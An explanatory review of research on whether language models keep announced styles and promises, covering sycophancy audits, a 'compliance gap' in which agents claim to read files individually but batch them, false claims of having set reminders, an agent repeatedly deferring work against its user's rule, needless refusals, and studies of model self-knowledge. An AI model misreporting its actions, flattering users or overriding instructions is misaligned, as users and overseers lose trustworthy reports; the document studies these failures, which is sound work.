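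### Why counting "honestly" does not measure flattery

Frequent sincerity markers such as "honestly" may just be verbal tics. Wu and colleagues count a phrase as a tic only if it recurs across comparable situations or within one long conversation, so GPT-4o's single "Honestly?" isn't evidence of one. Repeating "honestly" isn't always a tic either, since a model may need the word to distinguish a frank opinion from a polite one that the user has just asked it to draft.

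The review therefore proposes two rates for any phrase. If *N* is the number of replies, *n* the number that contain the phrase, and *u* the number in which a rater judges at least one use unnecessary or inappropriate, then:

*I* = *n* / *N*

*U* = *u* / *N*

If "honestly" appeared in 120 of 1,000 replies and raters found it unwarranted in 90 of them, *I* would be 12 percent and *U* would be 9 percent. These rates measure a habit of wording, but not whether the model praised bad plans.

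Testing whether a model is as critical as it says it will be requires comparing each verdict with what the plan deserved. Wu and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic if it contains unsupported agreement, disproportionate praise or unwarranted moral approval, or if the model reverses its answer under pressure without new evidence. A single sentence can make a reply sycophantic without containing a stock phrase, and a model can repeat such a phrase many times while correcting a user's false belief. If Anthropic's rule cut the number of replies containing "honestly" from 120 to five, but the model still overpraised 300 of the 1,000 plans, counting the word would make the model look much improved even though its verdicts hadn't changed.

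Anthropic uses a broader audit to measure sycophancy. Wu and colleagues report that, across about 4,000 automated investigations of each model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The difference is small, and the scores can't be converted into the percentage of ordinary conversations that are sycophantic. They also don't show whether replies with sincerity markers were more sycophantic than replies without them. To find out, researchers would have to label sincerity markers and sycophancy in the same replies.

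### Objections made for show

A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by criticising work that has no real fault. In a better version of the school trial, the researchers would assign pupils to the app at random and include everyone in the analysis. A model might still write, "I'm going to push back on this," then object that correlation isn't causation and that the sample could have been larger. The first objection is wrong for a randomised trial, and the second applies to nearly every study. The tone is critical and the rating may fall, but the author learns nothing useful.

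An objection of this kind can be harder to recognise than flattery, because disagreement looks like independent judgement. Yang and colleagues warn that expert-style language may make a model's criticism seem more systematic and authoritative without improving the model's judgement. Their results fit that concern, since the expert prompt increased the amount of argument far more than the share of high-order faults. But the researchers didn't check the extra objections against the papers, so the results don't show that those objections were empty.

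User reports are only anecdotal. In their review, Wu and colleagues cite a post on X whose author preferred the older Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash for advice, because the newer model's advice felt moralising. The post didn't include full prompts or replies, so readers can't tell whether the model raised pointless objections or valid ones that the user disliked. Wu and colleagues treat unwanted moral advice as a separate problem from sycophancy. They also warn that such posts can't be used to estimate how common a behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations the posts were drawn from.

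A fair test of announced criticism has to detect both failures. Researchers could take a set of drafts, each with one serious planted fault, and make a second version of each with the fault repaired. A critical reviewer should object to the faulty version and drop that objection for the repaired one. The useful figure is the difference between the two rates:

*S* = *P*(major objection | fault present) − *P*(major objection | fault repaired)

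In a hypothetical example, a flattering model raises a major objection to 20 percent of the faulty drafts and 5 percent of the repaired ones, so *S*, the difference between the two rates, is 15 points. A model that objects to almost everything has rates of 95 and 90 percent, so its *S* is only 5 points. Counting objections would make the second model look far more critical, but its objections barely depend on whether the draft has a fault. A careful reviewer might object to 80 percent of the faulty drafts and 10 percent of the repaired ones, a difference of 70 points.

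Researchers could make the same calculation separately for replies that open with "I'll be critical" and for other replies to the same drafts. If the replies with that opening contained more objections to faulty and repaired drafts alike, the model would be delivering the critical style it announced. Only a larger *S* would show that those replies also contained better criticism.

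## Do models keep promises about how they will work or what they will do later?

Promises about actions are easier to check than most promises about style, except those about length. To tell whether announced criticism is any good, for example, a researcher may have to plant faults in a draft. Actions often leave a clearer record. Many current systems are *agents*, language models that can call tools, such as a program that opens a file or sets a reminder, and the surrounding software logs every call. If an agent promises to read fifty files one at a time, the log shows whether it did. A researcher can also check a chatbot's list of tools to see whether it could send a reminder it promised for tomorrow.

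### Reading fifty files one at a time

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared what models said about following a procedure with what their logs showed:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the user's procedure, and the actual rate is the share in which it does. A model that claims to follow the procedure in nine sessions out of ten and follows it in four has a gap of 50 percentage points.

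In the main experiment, six models had to check fifty files individually but also had a tool that could process them all in one call. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to check the files individually in all ten sessions but used the tool every time. The other five models didn't read any files individually either, although the six together agreed to do so in at least 90 percent of sessions.

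Shin also tried prompts that invoked a senior auditor, mentioned a deadline or explicitly banned batch reading. The table shows the percentage of files each model read individually with these prompts.

| Model | Deadline | Senior auditor | Batch reading banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70 | 60 | 93 |
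| GPT-4o | 48 | 62 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 10 | 10 |

There is therefore only one prompt on which every model failed. Shin's example of that prompt, "check these files", doesn't specify a method, so some of the failure may reflect a weak request. Surprisingly, all six models read more files individually when given a deadline. If models take shortcuts to save effort, a deadline should make them take more.

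In a further test with three models, removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0 to 74.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini rose to 100 percent, while Llama reached only 24 percent. This shows that two of the models could follow the procedure, but it doesn't show that their promises had become more reliable, because removing the tool also removed the easiest way to break them. Under the default prompt, a single correction during the session made the models comply in all 30 sessions Shin tested.

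Compliance also depended on the task. The models recorded a reason for each decision, as an audit trail requires, 97 percent of the time. When the procedure was to find and mask personal data before analysing a file, they followed it only 4 percent of the time, even though this task had no batch tool. Shin thinks training rewards detailed explanations but not doing the steps in the right order. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't vary how the models were trained.

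The study has a single author, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents. Its best-supported finding, which is narrower than the headline result, is that a model's agreement to follow a procedure can be very weak evidence that it will do so in one situation, yet the same model complies after a small change to the prompt or tools.

### What the two theorems prove

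Shin's first theorem is meant to show that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The reward *R*(*y*) depends on the model's text *y*, while the benefit to the user, *U*(*b*), depends on the model's behaviour *b*. Suppose two versions of a model both write "I'll read each file individually", but only one does it. Both receive the same reward, so training doesn't favour the version that reads the files.

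That much follows from the assumptions. But the theorem's other conclusion, that verbal compliance will exceed actual compliance on average, requires training to push the model towards both making promises and taking shortcuts. The last step of the proof relies on these tendencies without deriving them. A reward that ignores behaviour is equally compatible with a model that keeps every promise. In the experiment, four of the six models read at least 90 percent of the files individually once the prompt banned batch reading.

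The second theorem concerns what a judge can learn from the text alone. It defines a residual:

*D* = *B* − *E*[*B* | *Y*]

*B* is the behaviour, and *E*[*B* | *Y*] is the best prediction of it from the text *Y*. The theorem states that no judgement *f*(*Y*) based only on the text contains any information about *D*:

*I*(*D*; *f*(*Y*)) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and *D* is what remains of the behaviour after subtracting everything the text predicts. The theorem therefore means that text can't reveal the part of behaviour it doesn't predict, but it doesn't limit how much text can predict.

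The proof also assumes that *D* is statistically independent of the text. For a yes-or-no outcome, this holds only if the text carries no information about compliance or determines it completely. Let *B* be 1 if a model keeps its promise and 0 if it doesn't. In an invented example, the model keeps its promise in 90 percent of sessions that end in a detailed report and 10 percent of those that end in a vague one. *D* is then 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed report, and 0.9 or −0.1 after a vague one. Its distribution depends on the text, so the theorem doesn't apply, yet a judge who had only the reports could be right 90 percent of the time.

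Shin's own tests suggest that the text carried a little information. Language models that judged 29 items from text alone were right 40 to 53 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for guessing among three categories. Nine human raters barely agreed (κ = 0.13), and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Random guessing would have identified about five. The raters may have been too suspicious, so their errors don't necessarily mean that the text contained no evidence.

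Shin's concern matters more for a claim such as "I read your whole draft carefully" than for visible style, which readers can check on the page. An agent could make that claim and write a convincing review after opening only the first chapter, and only the log would show that it hadn't opened the rest.

### Promises the system cannot keep

Models sometimes make promises they cannot keep. If a chatbot without a scheduler says "I'll remind you tomorrow", no reminder will come, because the model won't run again until the user writes. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models with 293 requests that invite such promises, including "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning."

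The researchers used five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that carries over between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff. A reply failed if it promised something the system couldn't do, claimed an action that no tool call had performed, or promised something the system could do without making the tool call needed to do it.

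When four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and the prompt didn't describe their limits, they made impossible promises in 37.2 percent of replies. They made false claims such as "Done! I've set a reminder" in another 8.7 percent, for a total failure rate of 45.9 percent. The frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of replies, mostly because it said it couldn't do the task or explained how the user could do it.

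These figures come from an automated checker, in which a language model extracted the promises from each reply and fixed rules compared most of them with the setup. The checker's verdicts agreed fairly well with 400 human labels (κ = 0.70), though two people agreed with each other much better (κ = 0.94). Its errors were mostly acceptable replies that it flagged. Even if all such disagreements were false alarms, the open models' failure rate would be at least 31.5 percent.

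The frontier model's result is less certain. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the language model inside the checker, so it judged its own replies, and the human labels covered only the four open models. It ran at a different temperature, a setting that controls randomness. The difference between 45.9 and 4.4 percent is large enough that current frontier models probably make fewer empty promises, but the 4.4 percent figure could be too low.

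These rates also don't describe ordinary conversations. More than half of the requests came from handwritten templates, because the researchers found almost no suitable requests in public chat logs. In a separate search of logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged 2.7 apparent empty promises per 1,000 replies. People confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed, which suggests a true rate of about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the others were promises in stories or emails that users had asked the model to write.

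Tang and colleagues then tried three ways to prevent failures in the open models. The first added a short description of what the system could do between messages. The second, a "capability card", told the model to call the right tool or admit that it couldn't help. The third ran the checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any that failed. The table gives changes in percentage points. In a needless refusal, the model declines a request its tools could handle.

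| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting looks best, but the comparison probably favours it because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting also did more harm when the model had a memory tool, adding 5 points of needless refusals. It removes a bad promise to set a reminder but doesn't set the reminder, because it leaves the tool calls unchanged.

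The requests closest to style promises were those that asked the model to remember something for next time. Without tools or a description of their limits, the open models failed on 82 percent of these. Even with a memory tool, the models falsely claimed to have saved something in about 10 percent of replies. A promise to write shorter answers "from now on" likewise can't carry over to a new conversation if the system has no memory. Within a single conversation, the model needs no tool to keep that promise, since it can read the request and its promise as long as both remain in its input.

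### Commitments made before the pressure starts

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for a more general kind of promise. Before each workplace scenario, drawn from one of twelve regulated fields, they asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. The model then chose among several actions, received an objection to its choice, and chose again.

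A separate model rated every opening commitment at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant rarely making exceptions to the rules. With the standard instructions, Gemma 4's final choice still broke the rules in 2.9 percent of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's in 5.5 percent and GLM-5.3-Flash's in 6.2 percent.

The researchers call this a say-do gap, but it is just the share of runs that broke the rules, because every run began with a strong commitment. Without uncommitted runs for comparison, the study can't show whether committing made a model more likely to comply. The figures also count only the final choice, so they may include runs where the model had already chosen wrongly before the objection.

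All three models kept their promises in more than 93 percent of runs, a far higher rate than in Shin's default condition. This may be partly because choosing the right option in a multiple-choice scenario takes no more work than choosing the wrong one, while reading fifty files takes fifty steps. Style announcements also differ in how much work they take to fulfil. A model that says "I'll be blunt" can give a blunt verdict in one sentence, but staying blunt for a whole review requires many separate choices.

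### Promises to drop a habit

In an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user reports telling ChatGPT not to use em dashes. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had understood and saved the preference, then kept using them in the same conversation. Another user replied that ChatGPT sometimes left an em dash in a sentence even when asked to remove that particular one. Forgetting an old promise can't explain that failure, because the user had just made the request. The posts don't include transcripts, and we can't tell from them how common the problem was.

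In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT now obeyed a ban on em dashes in a user's custom instructions, which are standing preferences entered in the settings, as Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports. The announcement is about instructions from the user, and a model could follow those reliably but still break promises it had made in conversation.

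A software developer writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, gives a fuller account. The developer was using Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to plan work on an open-source project and supervise a second agent. The project had no deadline, and the developer had told Cowork to fix every known problem in the current release. Cowork kept proposing to leave some for a later version, often under the label "carry-forward".

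When the developer asked what the term meant, the agent replied that it had been "inventing a phantom future release to defer work into." Within a day, it postponed fixing 11 of the 15 problems found in a code review. The developer objected and the agent admitted the habit again, but the next morning it proposed releasing the software with seven known bugs. In another exchange, the agent quoted the ban on postponing work and recommended postponing some in the same message, so in that case at least, the rule was still in its input.

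These were admissions of a habit more than explicit promises to stop. The case is also only one developer's experience, and the developer relied on the agent to find examples in about six weeks of chat history. Still, it shows why a model's accurate description of its mistake is weak evidence that it won't repeat it. The developer eventually wrote a general rule that replies should end when the work is done, without proposing or queuing more. The original pattern had not returned after hundreds of turns, though the agent predicted that the tendency would reappear in another form.

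*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar under controlled conditions. The researchers gave two Gemini 2.5 models an ambiguous request, explained in a later message what the user had meant, and recorded how often the models acknowledged the correction and how often they revised their work.

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
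|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% |

In coding, acknowledgement was 7.1 points more common than revision. If both figures cover the same replies, the models acknowledged the correction without acting on it in between 7.1 and 13.6 percent of cases, the upper limit being the share with no revision. In writing, the models often made the change without mentioning it, and they acknowledged a correction without acting on it in at most 5.7 percent of cases. Style promises may be closer to the writing tasks, since changing tone doesn't usually require the restructuring that changing a program can. But a revision could still be incomplete, and one of the two models was also the judge.

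An apology is an even weaker sign of change. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines replies to users who disagree with a model. Of the replies with an apology, 58.7 percent kept the original claim, compared with 68.1 percent of those without one, so a reader could learn little from an apology about whether the model had changed its answer. Keeping the claim may have been right, since users can be wrong. Apologies may be more informative in other settings. In the repeated games of *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude was generally more likely to cooperate in the next round if it had apologised for failing to cooperate.

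### "I'll be shorter from now on"

No published test appears to isolate the effect of a model's own promise to write shorter replies. Several studies have tested the related problem of whether models keep following a user's instruction over many turns, but those tests involve the user's authority as well as the model's promise.

One difficulty is that replies can get longer by default. In the simulated emotional conversations of *EIBench* (2026), an untrained base model's average reply grew from 78 characters in the first turn to 161 in the eighth, possibly because the simulated users became harder to deal with. A promise of brevity might slow such growth without stopping it. In an invented example, a model promises shorter replies and then goes from 200 words to 220 over five turns, but would have reached 300 without the promise. The model broke its promise, but making it still shortened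 the fifth reply by 80 words.

Models can also follow an instruction less closely as a conversation goes on. *DIAL* (2026), a study of methods for controlling what models write about and how, requested a concept only in the first of ten turns. The concept became weaker in later replies, both with ordinary prompting and with the study's own method, although training on longer conversations reduced the decline. Many of these concepts aren't matters of length or tone, so instructions about response style may not weaken at the same rate.

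Models seem to keep to length limits better when they are more capable or when the user repeats the limit. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), models had to rewrite a passage in 100 to 130 words on every turn. GPT-4.1 stayed within the limit, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B exceeded it on the second and third turns and returned to it after a reminder on the fourth. This is a single example with an exact limit, and "shorter" is a much less specific target. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests models in 50-turn conversations in which the user's constraints change and the model gets no feedback. Like the earlier example, it tests whether models do what users ask rather than what the models themselves promise.

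A model's earlier replies may affect how it responds later more than its promise does. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, models followed early instructions as well or better when the conversation contained more audio. The researchers suggest this was partly because the earlier replies, which they had checked, followed the instructions and gave the models examples to copy. By the same logic, a model that promises brevity may keep its answers short if the first one is short, but a long first answer would give it the wrong example.

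To separate these influences, researchers could take conversations in which a user asks for shorter answers and the model agrees. Before the model continues, they would delete the agreement from half of the conversations, leaving the request and earlier replies in place. If the later answers were equally short in both halves, the promise would have had no measurable effect. Researchers would also need conversations in which the model promises shorter answers without being asked, because a user's request couldn't explain any change there.

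## Do models know their own habits well enough to announce them?

When a model opens with "I'll keep this short", it may be using knowledge of its own answers or repeating a phrase that assistants often use. The answer can turn out short in either case. Almost anyone could predict a short answer to a question about the capital of France, so a correct prediction of that answer's length isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Philosophers call knowledge of one's own states that outsiders lack *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer from your behaviour. The usual test for a language model is whether it predicts its own replies better than another model can with the same evidence.

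"I tend to be wordy" describes a habit across many replies, while "this will be long" predicts the length of one. A model that correctly described itself as wordy could open every reply with "this will be long" and usually be right, even if it couldn't predict which replies would be short. Another model might predict the length of each reply correctly without being able to report that it writes more than its competitors.

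### Asking models how they behave

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know their own habits. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, sycophancy, accuracy on exam questions, cheating on a task's scoring, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, breaking company policy (two tests) and harmful behaviour by agents. None of these is a response style, although sycophancy is closely related to announced honesty. The researchers tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

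They first measured how often each model showed a behaviour under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition was an academic subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked the models to predict these rates. A high correlation between predicted and measured rates would mean that the model could predict when it was most likely to give way.

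| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Model, asked directly about itself | +0.04 |
| Model, asked about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Model, asked to choose between two situations | +0.22 |
| Model, given its own record under other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | +0.28 |
| Model, given the exact test questions | +0.24 |
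| Model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | +0.53 |

The direct answers were almost useless, partly because some models denied the behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject, and a constant prediction scores zero. Making a model choose between two situations avoided this problem. But denial can't fully explain the poor scores, because the models did just as badly (+0.06) when they predicted their accuracy in different subjects. The other models' average accuracy predicted the same results very well (+0.83).

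When the models had the exact questions, their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour at least as well (+0.28) as their answers about themselves (+0.24), a difference within the margin of error. Each model's answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly describe how AI assistants behave in general, which they could have learned from text about assistants.

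A generic description can still be accurate if all assistants behave alike. The researchers therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behaviour was specific to that model:

specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The specific share was only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so a model had little to know about itself there. It had much more to know on some tests of agents, where the share reached about 0.97. The share is probably substantial for length too, since models such as Grok 4 and Kimi K3 usually write very different amounts.

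When the models saw the exact questions, their predictions added a little information beyond what could be inferred from other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.12). This may reflect either self-knowledge or careful reading of the questions. The frontier models' direct self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models' on the four tests used for this comparison, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage.

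Asking models about themselves made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 0.15 lower than those of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference fell to 0.09 when the models had the exact questions. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. If the same bias affects style, models would be more likely to overstate their candour than their brevity, because candour sounds more like a virtue.

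### Self-rated and measured wordiness

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested habits much closer to announced style. The study compares models with one another to see whether those that call themselves wordy are wordier than the rest. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model can accurately describe how its own behaviour varies between situations.

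Each of the 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items about its own behaviour, 30 times each. Their answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models then replied five times to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, producing 2,500 replies. Three LLM judges rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

The models described themselves consistently, but their descriptions were only weakly related to how people saw them. Across the five qualities, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings averaged 0.09. For boldness, the quality closest to bluntness, it was 0.10. For guardedness it was −0.14, even though this was the quality people agreed on most. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

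Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models the 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras also compared the verbosity ratings with features that a program can count:

| Feature of the replies | Correlation with self-rated verbosity | With human ratings | With LLM judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Disclaimers | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
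| Offers of further help | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

A model's claim to be wordy was therefore a poor guide to how many words it wrote. One reason is that the verbosity items were largely about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, which can appear in fairly short replies. The models may have had some idea of how often they add these extras but not of how long their replies were. The evidence that they knew even this much is weak, because the interval for offers of help only just excludes zero.

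The judges' ratings followed word count much more closely than the human ratings did. Contreras interprets this as a known bias in which LLM judges treat length as verbosity, even though a long answer may contain nothing unnecessary. But some of the difference probably comes from noise in the human ratings, which covered fewer replies and had an estimated reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

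0.44 / √0.31 ≈ 0.79

After this correction, the human figure is much closer to the judges' 0.87. The reliability estimate is uncertain, so the correction is rough and the study doesn't establish how large the bias is. For an announcement such as "this will be short", a researcher can avoid the bias by counting words. This is harder for "I won't ramble", because a judge that penalises length could mark a long but focused answer as a failure.

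A study that used only LLM judges could also overestimate how accurately models describe themselves. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and structuring answers, the models' self-ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same replies. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but it may not hold up, because it comes from a single test with no correction for multiple comparisons.

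The self-ratings also depended on the format of the question. When Contreras used scenarios with four options instead of agree-or-disagree statements, the models' rankings on the same qualities were almost uncorrelated with their earlier rankings (the average correlation was −0.07). The questionnaire may therefore measure how models fill in questionnaires, and a spontaneous "I tend to go on a bit" might be either more or less accurate than these ratings.

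### When the model can see what it said

Unlike these questionnaires, an announcement stays in the model's input while the model writes the answer. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested how much this matters. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as how they would respond to social pressure, and then gave them the task. Neither the questions nor the task included an instruction to behave consistently.

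When models stated their intentions and did the tasks in the same conversation, the correlation between intentions and behaviour averaged 0.40 over three tasks, about as high as in studies of people. On a fourth task, which measured implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be unbiased gave more stereotyped answers. The researchers had expected this because people can show the same pattern, but including that task lowers the average to 0.25. The correlation also varied widely between models, from +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

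Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing on the same three tasks, even within one conversation. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had found that models describe their traits consistently, but that those descriptions rarely match their behaviour. So "I'll disagree if you're wrong about this" may predict a model's behaviour better than "I'm an independent thinker".

However, the link between intention and behaviour largely disappeared for sycophancy when the researchers put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The models seem to have matched their stated intentions mainly because those intentions, or the questions that prompted them, were still in the input. The questions described particular policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it. Similarly, writing "I'll be blunt" could make a model blunter even if the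 model could not accurately describe its usual manner.

### Evidence that models can predict themselves

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their replies to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether the answer would be an even number. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompts rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

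To check whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour, they also trained models to predict each other. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did.

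In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. This result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

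But the models failed on the properties most relevant to announced style. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time about whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 percent of the time.

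Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, questioned whether a model shows special access to itself just by predicting its own behavior better than a different model does. Two models can differ so much that each predicts the other poorly, even if neither has any special access to itself. Their study therefore included nearly identical models, such as versions of one model that differed only in their random starting values.

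Song and colleagues asked 21 open models which of two sentences was better English, or which of two words was a better continuation. They then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to each option. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should have matched them better than they matched a very similar model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own behavior and found little ability before training, so the two results don't directly conflict. Models that volunteer an announcement in ordinary use usually haven't had such training, so the results from untrained models are more relevant here.

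More recent work offers some evidence of self-knowledge without special training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, including stronger ones. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict an early word of their reply without reasoning first. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, was right 60 percent of the time, and the worst, Hermes 4 405B, 38 percent. Averaged over four kinds of task, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.02). But the comparison didn't use nearly identical models, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

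Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning through it at length, which is closer to predicting the character of a whole reply. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But the prompt told the model to imagine reaching a conclusion after detailed reasoning, so the predictions may reflect a more careful judgement of the dilemma rather than self-knowledge. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the prediction prompt spread attention over more of the text, which fits this explanation. The researchers didn't test length, bluntness or any other style.

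*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a higher standard for introspection, requiring both privileged access and an internal representation *about* the model's own processing. A model that runs through its likely answer and reads off the second letter would meet only the first condition. An announcement of style doesn't need to meet the second, because "briefly" would be useful to readers if it reliably depended on how the model was about to answer, whatever the mechanism. The first condition matters more here, and Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input could match models on some supposed tests of introspection.

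*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, and Geiping (2026) says in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that the wider question of whether models can introspect is unresolved.

### Why a first word is easier to predict than a whole reply

Binder and colleagues suggest that their models predicted their own behavior by *self-simulation*. For example, if a model is asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount", it might work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This is possible because the model computes the first token of a completion in a single pass, which may have room for one more step.

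Later words in a reply are hard to predict because they depend on words the model hasn't written yet. If the most likely word has an 80 percent chance at every step, the most likely three-word opening has a 51 percent chance of appearing, and the most likely ten-word opening has an 11 percent chance. Even if the software always picks the most likely word, the model normally has to write the second word before it can compute the third. Binder and colleagues' trained GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer when it had to predict the third word of its reply.

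Predicting that a reply will be short doesn't require knowing its exact words, because many different replies to the same prompt *x* would count as short. The chance of a short reply is the sum of all their probabilities:

*P*(short | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*), over every short reply *y*

No model can add up so many possibilities in one pass, so it needs a learned shortcut, such as an association between factual questions and short answers. Such a shortcut probably exists, because probes can read a rough estimate of length from a model's activations before the reply begins. The difficulty is putting this estimate into words. Bluntness may be even harder to announce accurately than length, since a reply can start bluntly and soften after a few sentences of criticism.

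A habit shows up only across many replies. Blandfort and Pawar argue that a model's weights produce the habit but that no single pass represents it, so the model has no representation of it to report. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to produce sequences of flips for named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. For some coins, they also taught it to state that chance. For the others, the model produced suitable sequences, but the chances it stated were less accurate than always giving the average (*R*² = −0.23). After training that rewarded statements for matching the model's own flips, *R*² rose to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, and reached 0.64 on ten coins left out of that training. So a model can have a habit it can't describe, and training can teach it to describe that habit, at least for something as simple as a biased coin.

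Binder et al. and Naphade et al. both had their models predict without reasoning first. In ordinary use, a model may draft its answer in a reasoning trace and then begin the visible reply with "briefly". It could get this right just by reading the draft, as could anyone else with access to the trace. To test whether the announcement draws on more than the trace, a researcher could give a second model the same prompt and trace and ask it whether the answer will be short. If the second model is right as often as the announcement, then "briefly" isn't evidence that the first model has special knowledge of itself, though it may still help a user who can't see the trace.

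## What in training separates the announcement from the answer?

Training could stop a model from breaking its announcements without teaching it to predict its own replies. If training penalised every long reply that opened with "briefly", the model could learn to write less after the word or to stop using it. Nobody appears to have traced a broken style announcement back to its cause, but there are four plausible explanations for why mismatches survive training, and more than one could be true. Reward models may score a reply higher for the claim itself, different pressures may shape the opening and the body, style training may have side effects, and models may pick up words from the text that guides their training.

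### What the reward model can see

When an agent claims to have read fifty files one at a time, a reward based only on its text is the same whether or not it did. Style announcements are easier to check because the evidence is in the reply itself. If a reply opens with "briefly" and runs to 400 words, the reward model could penalise the mismatch without any extra information.

This works less well for "I'm not sure", "honestly" or "from now on", which nobody can check from the reply alone.

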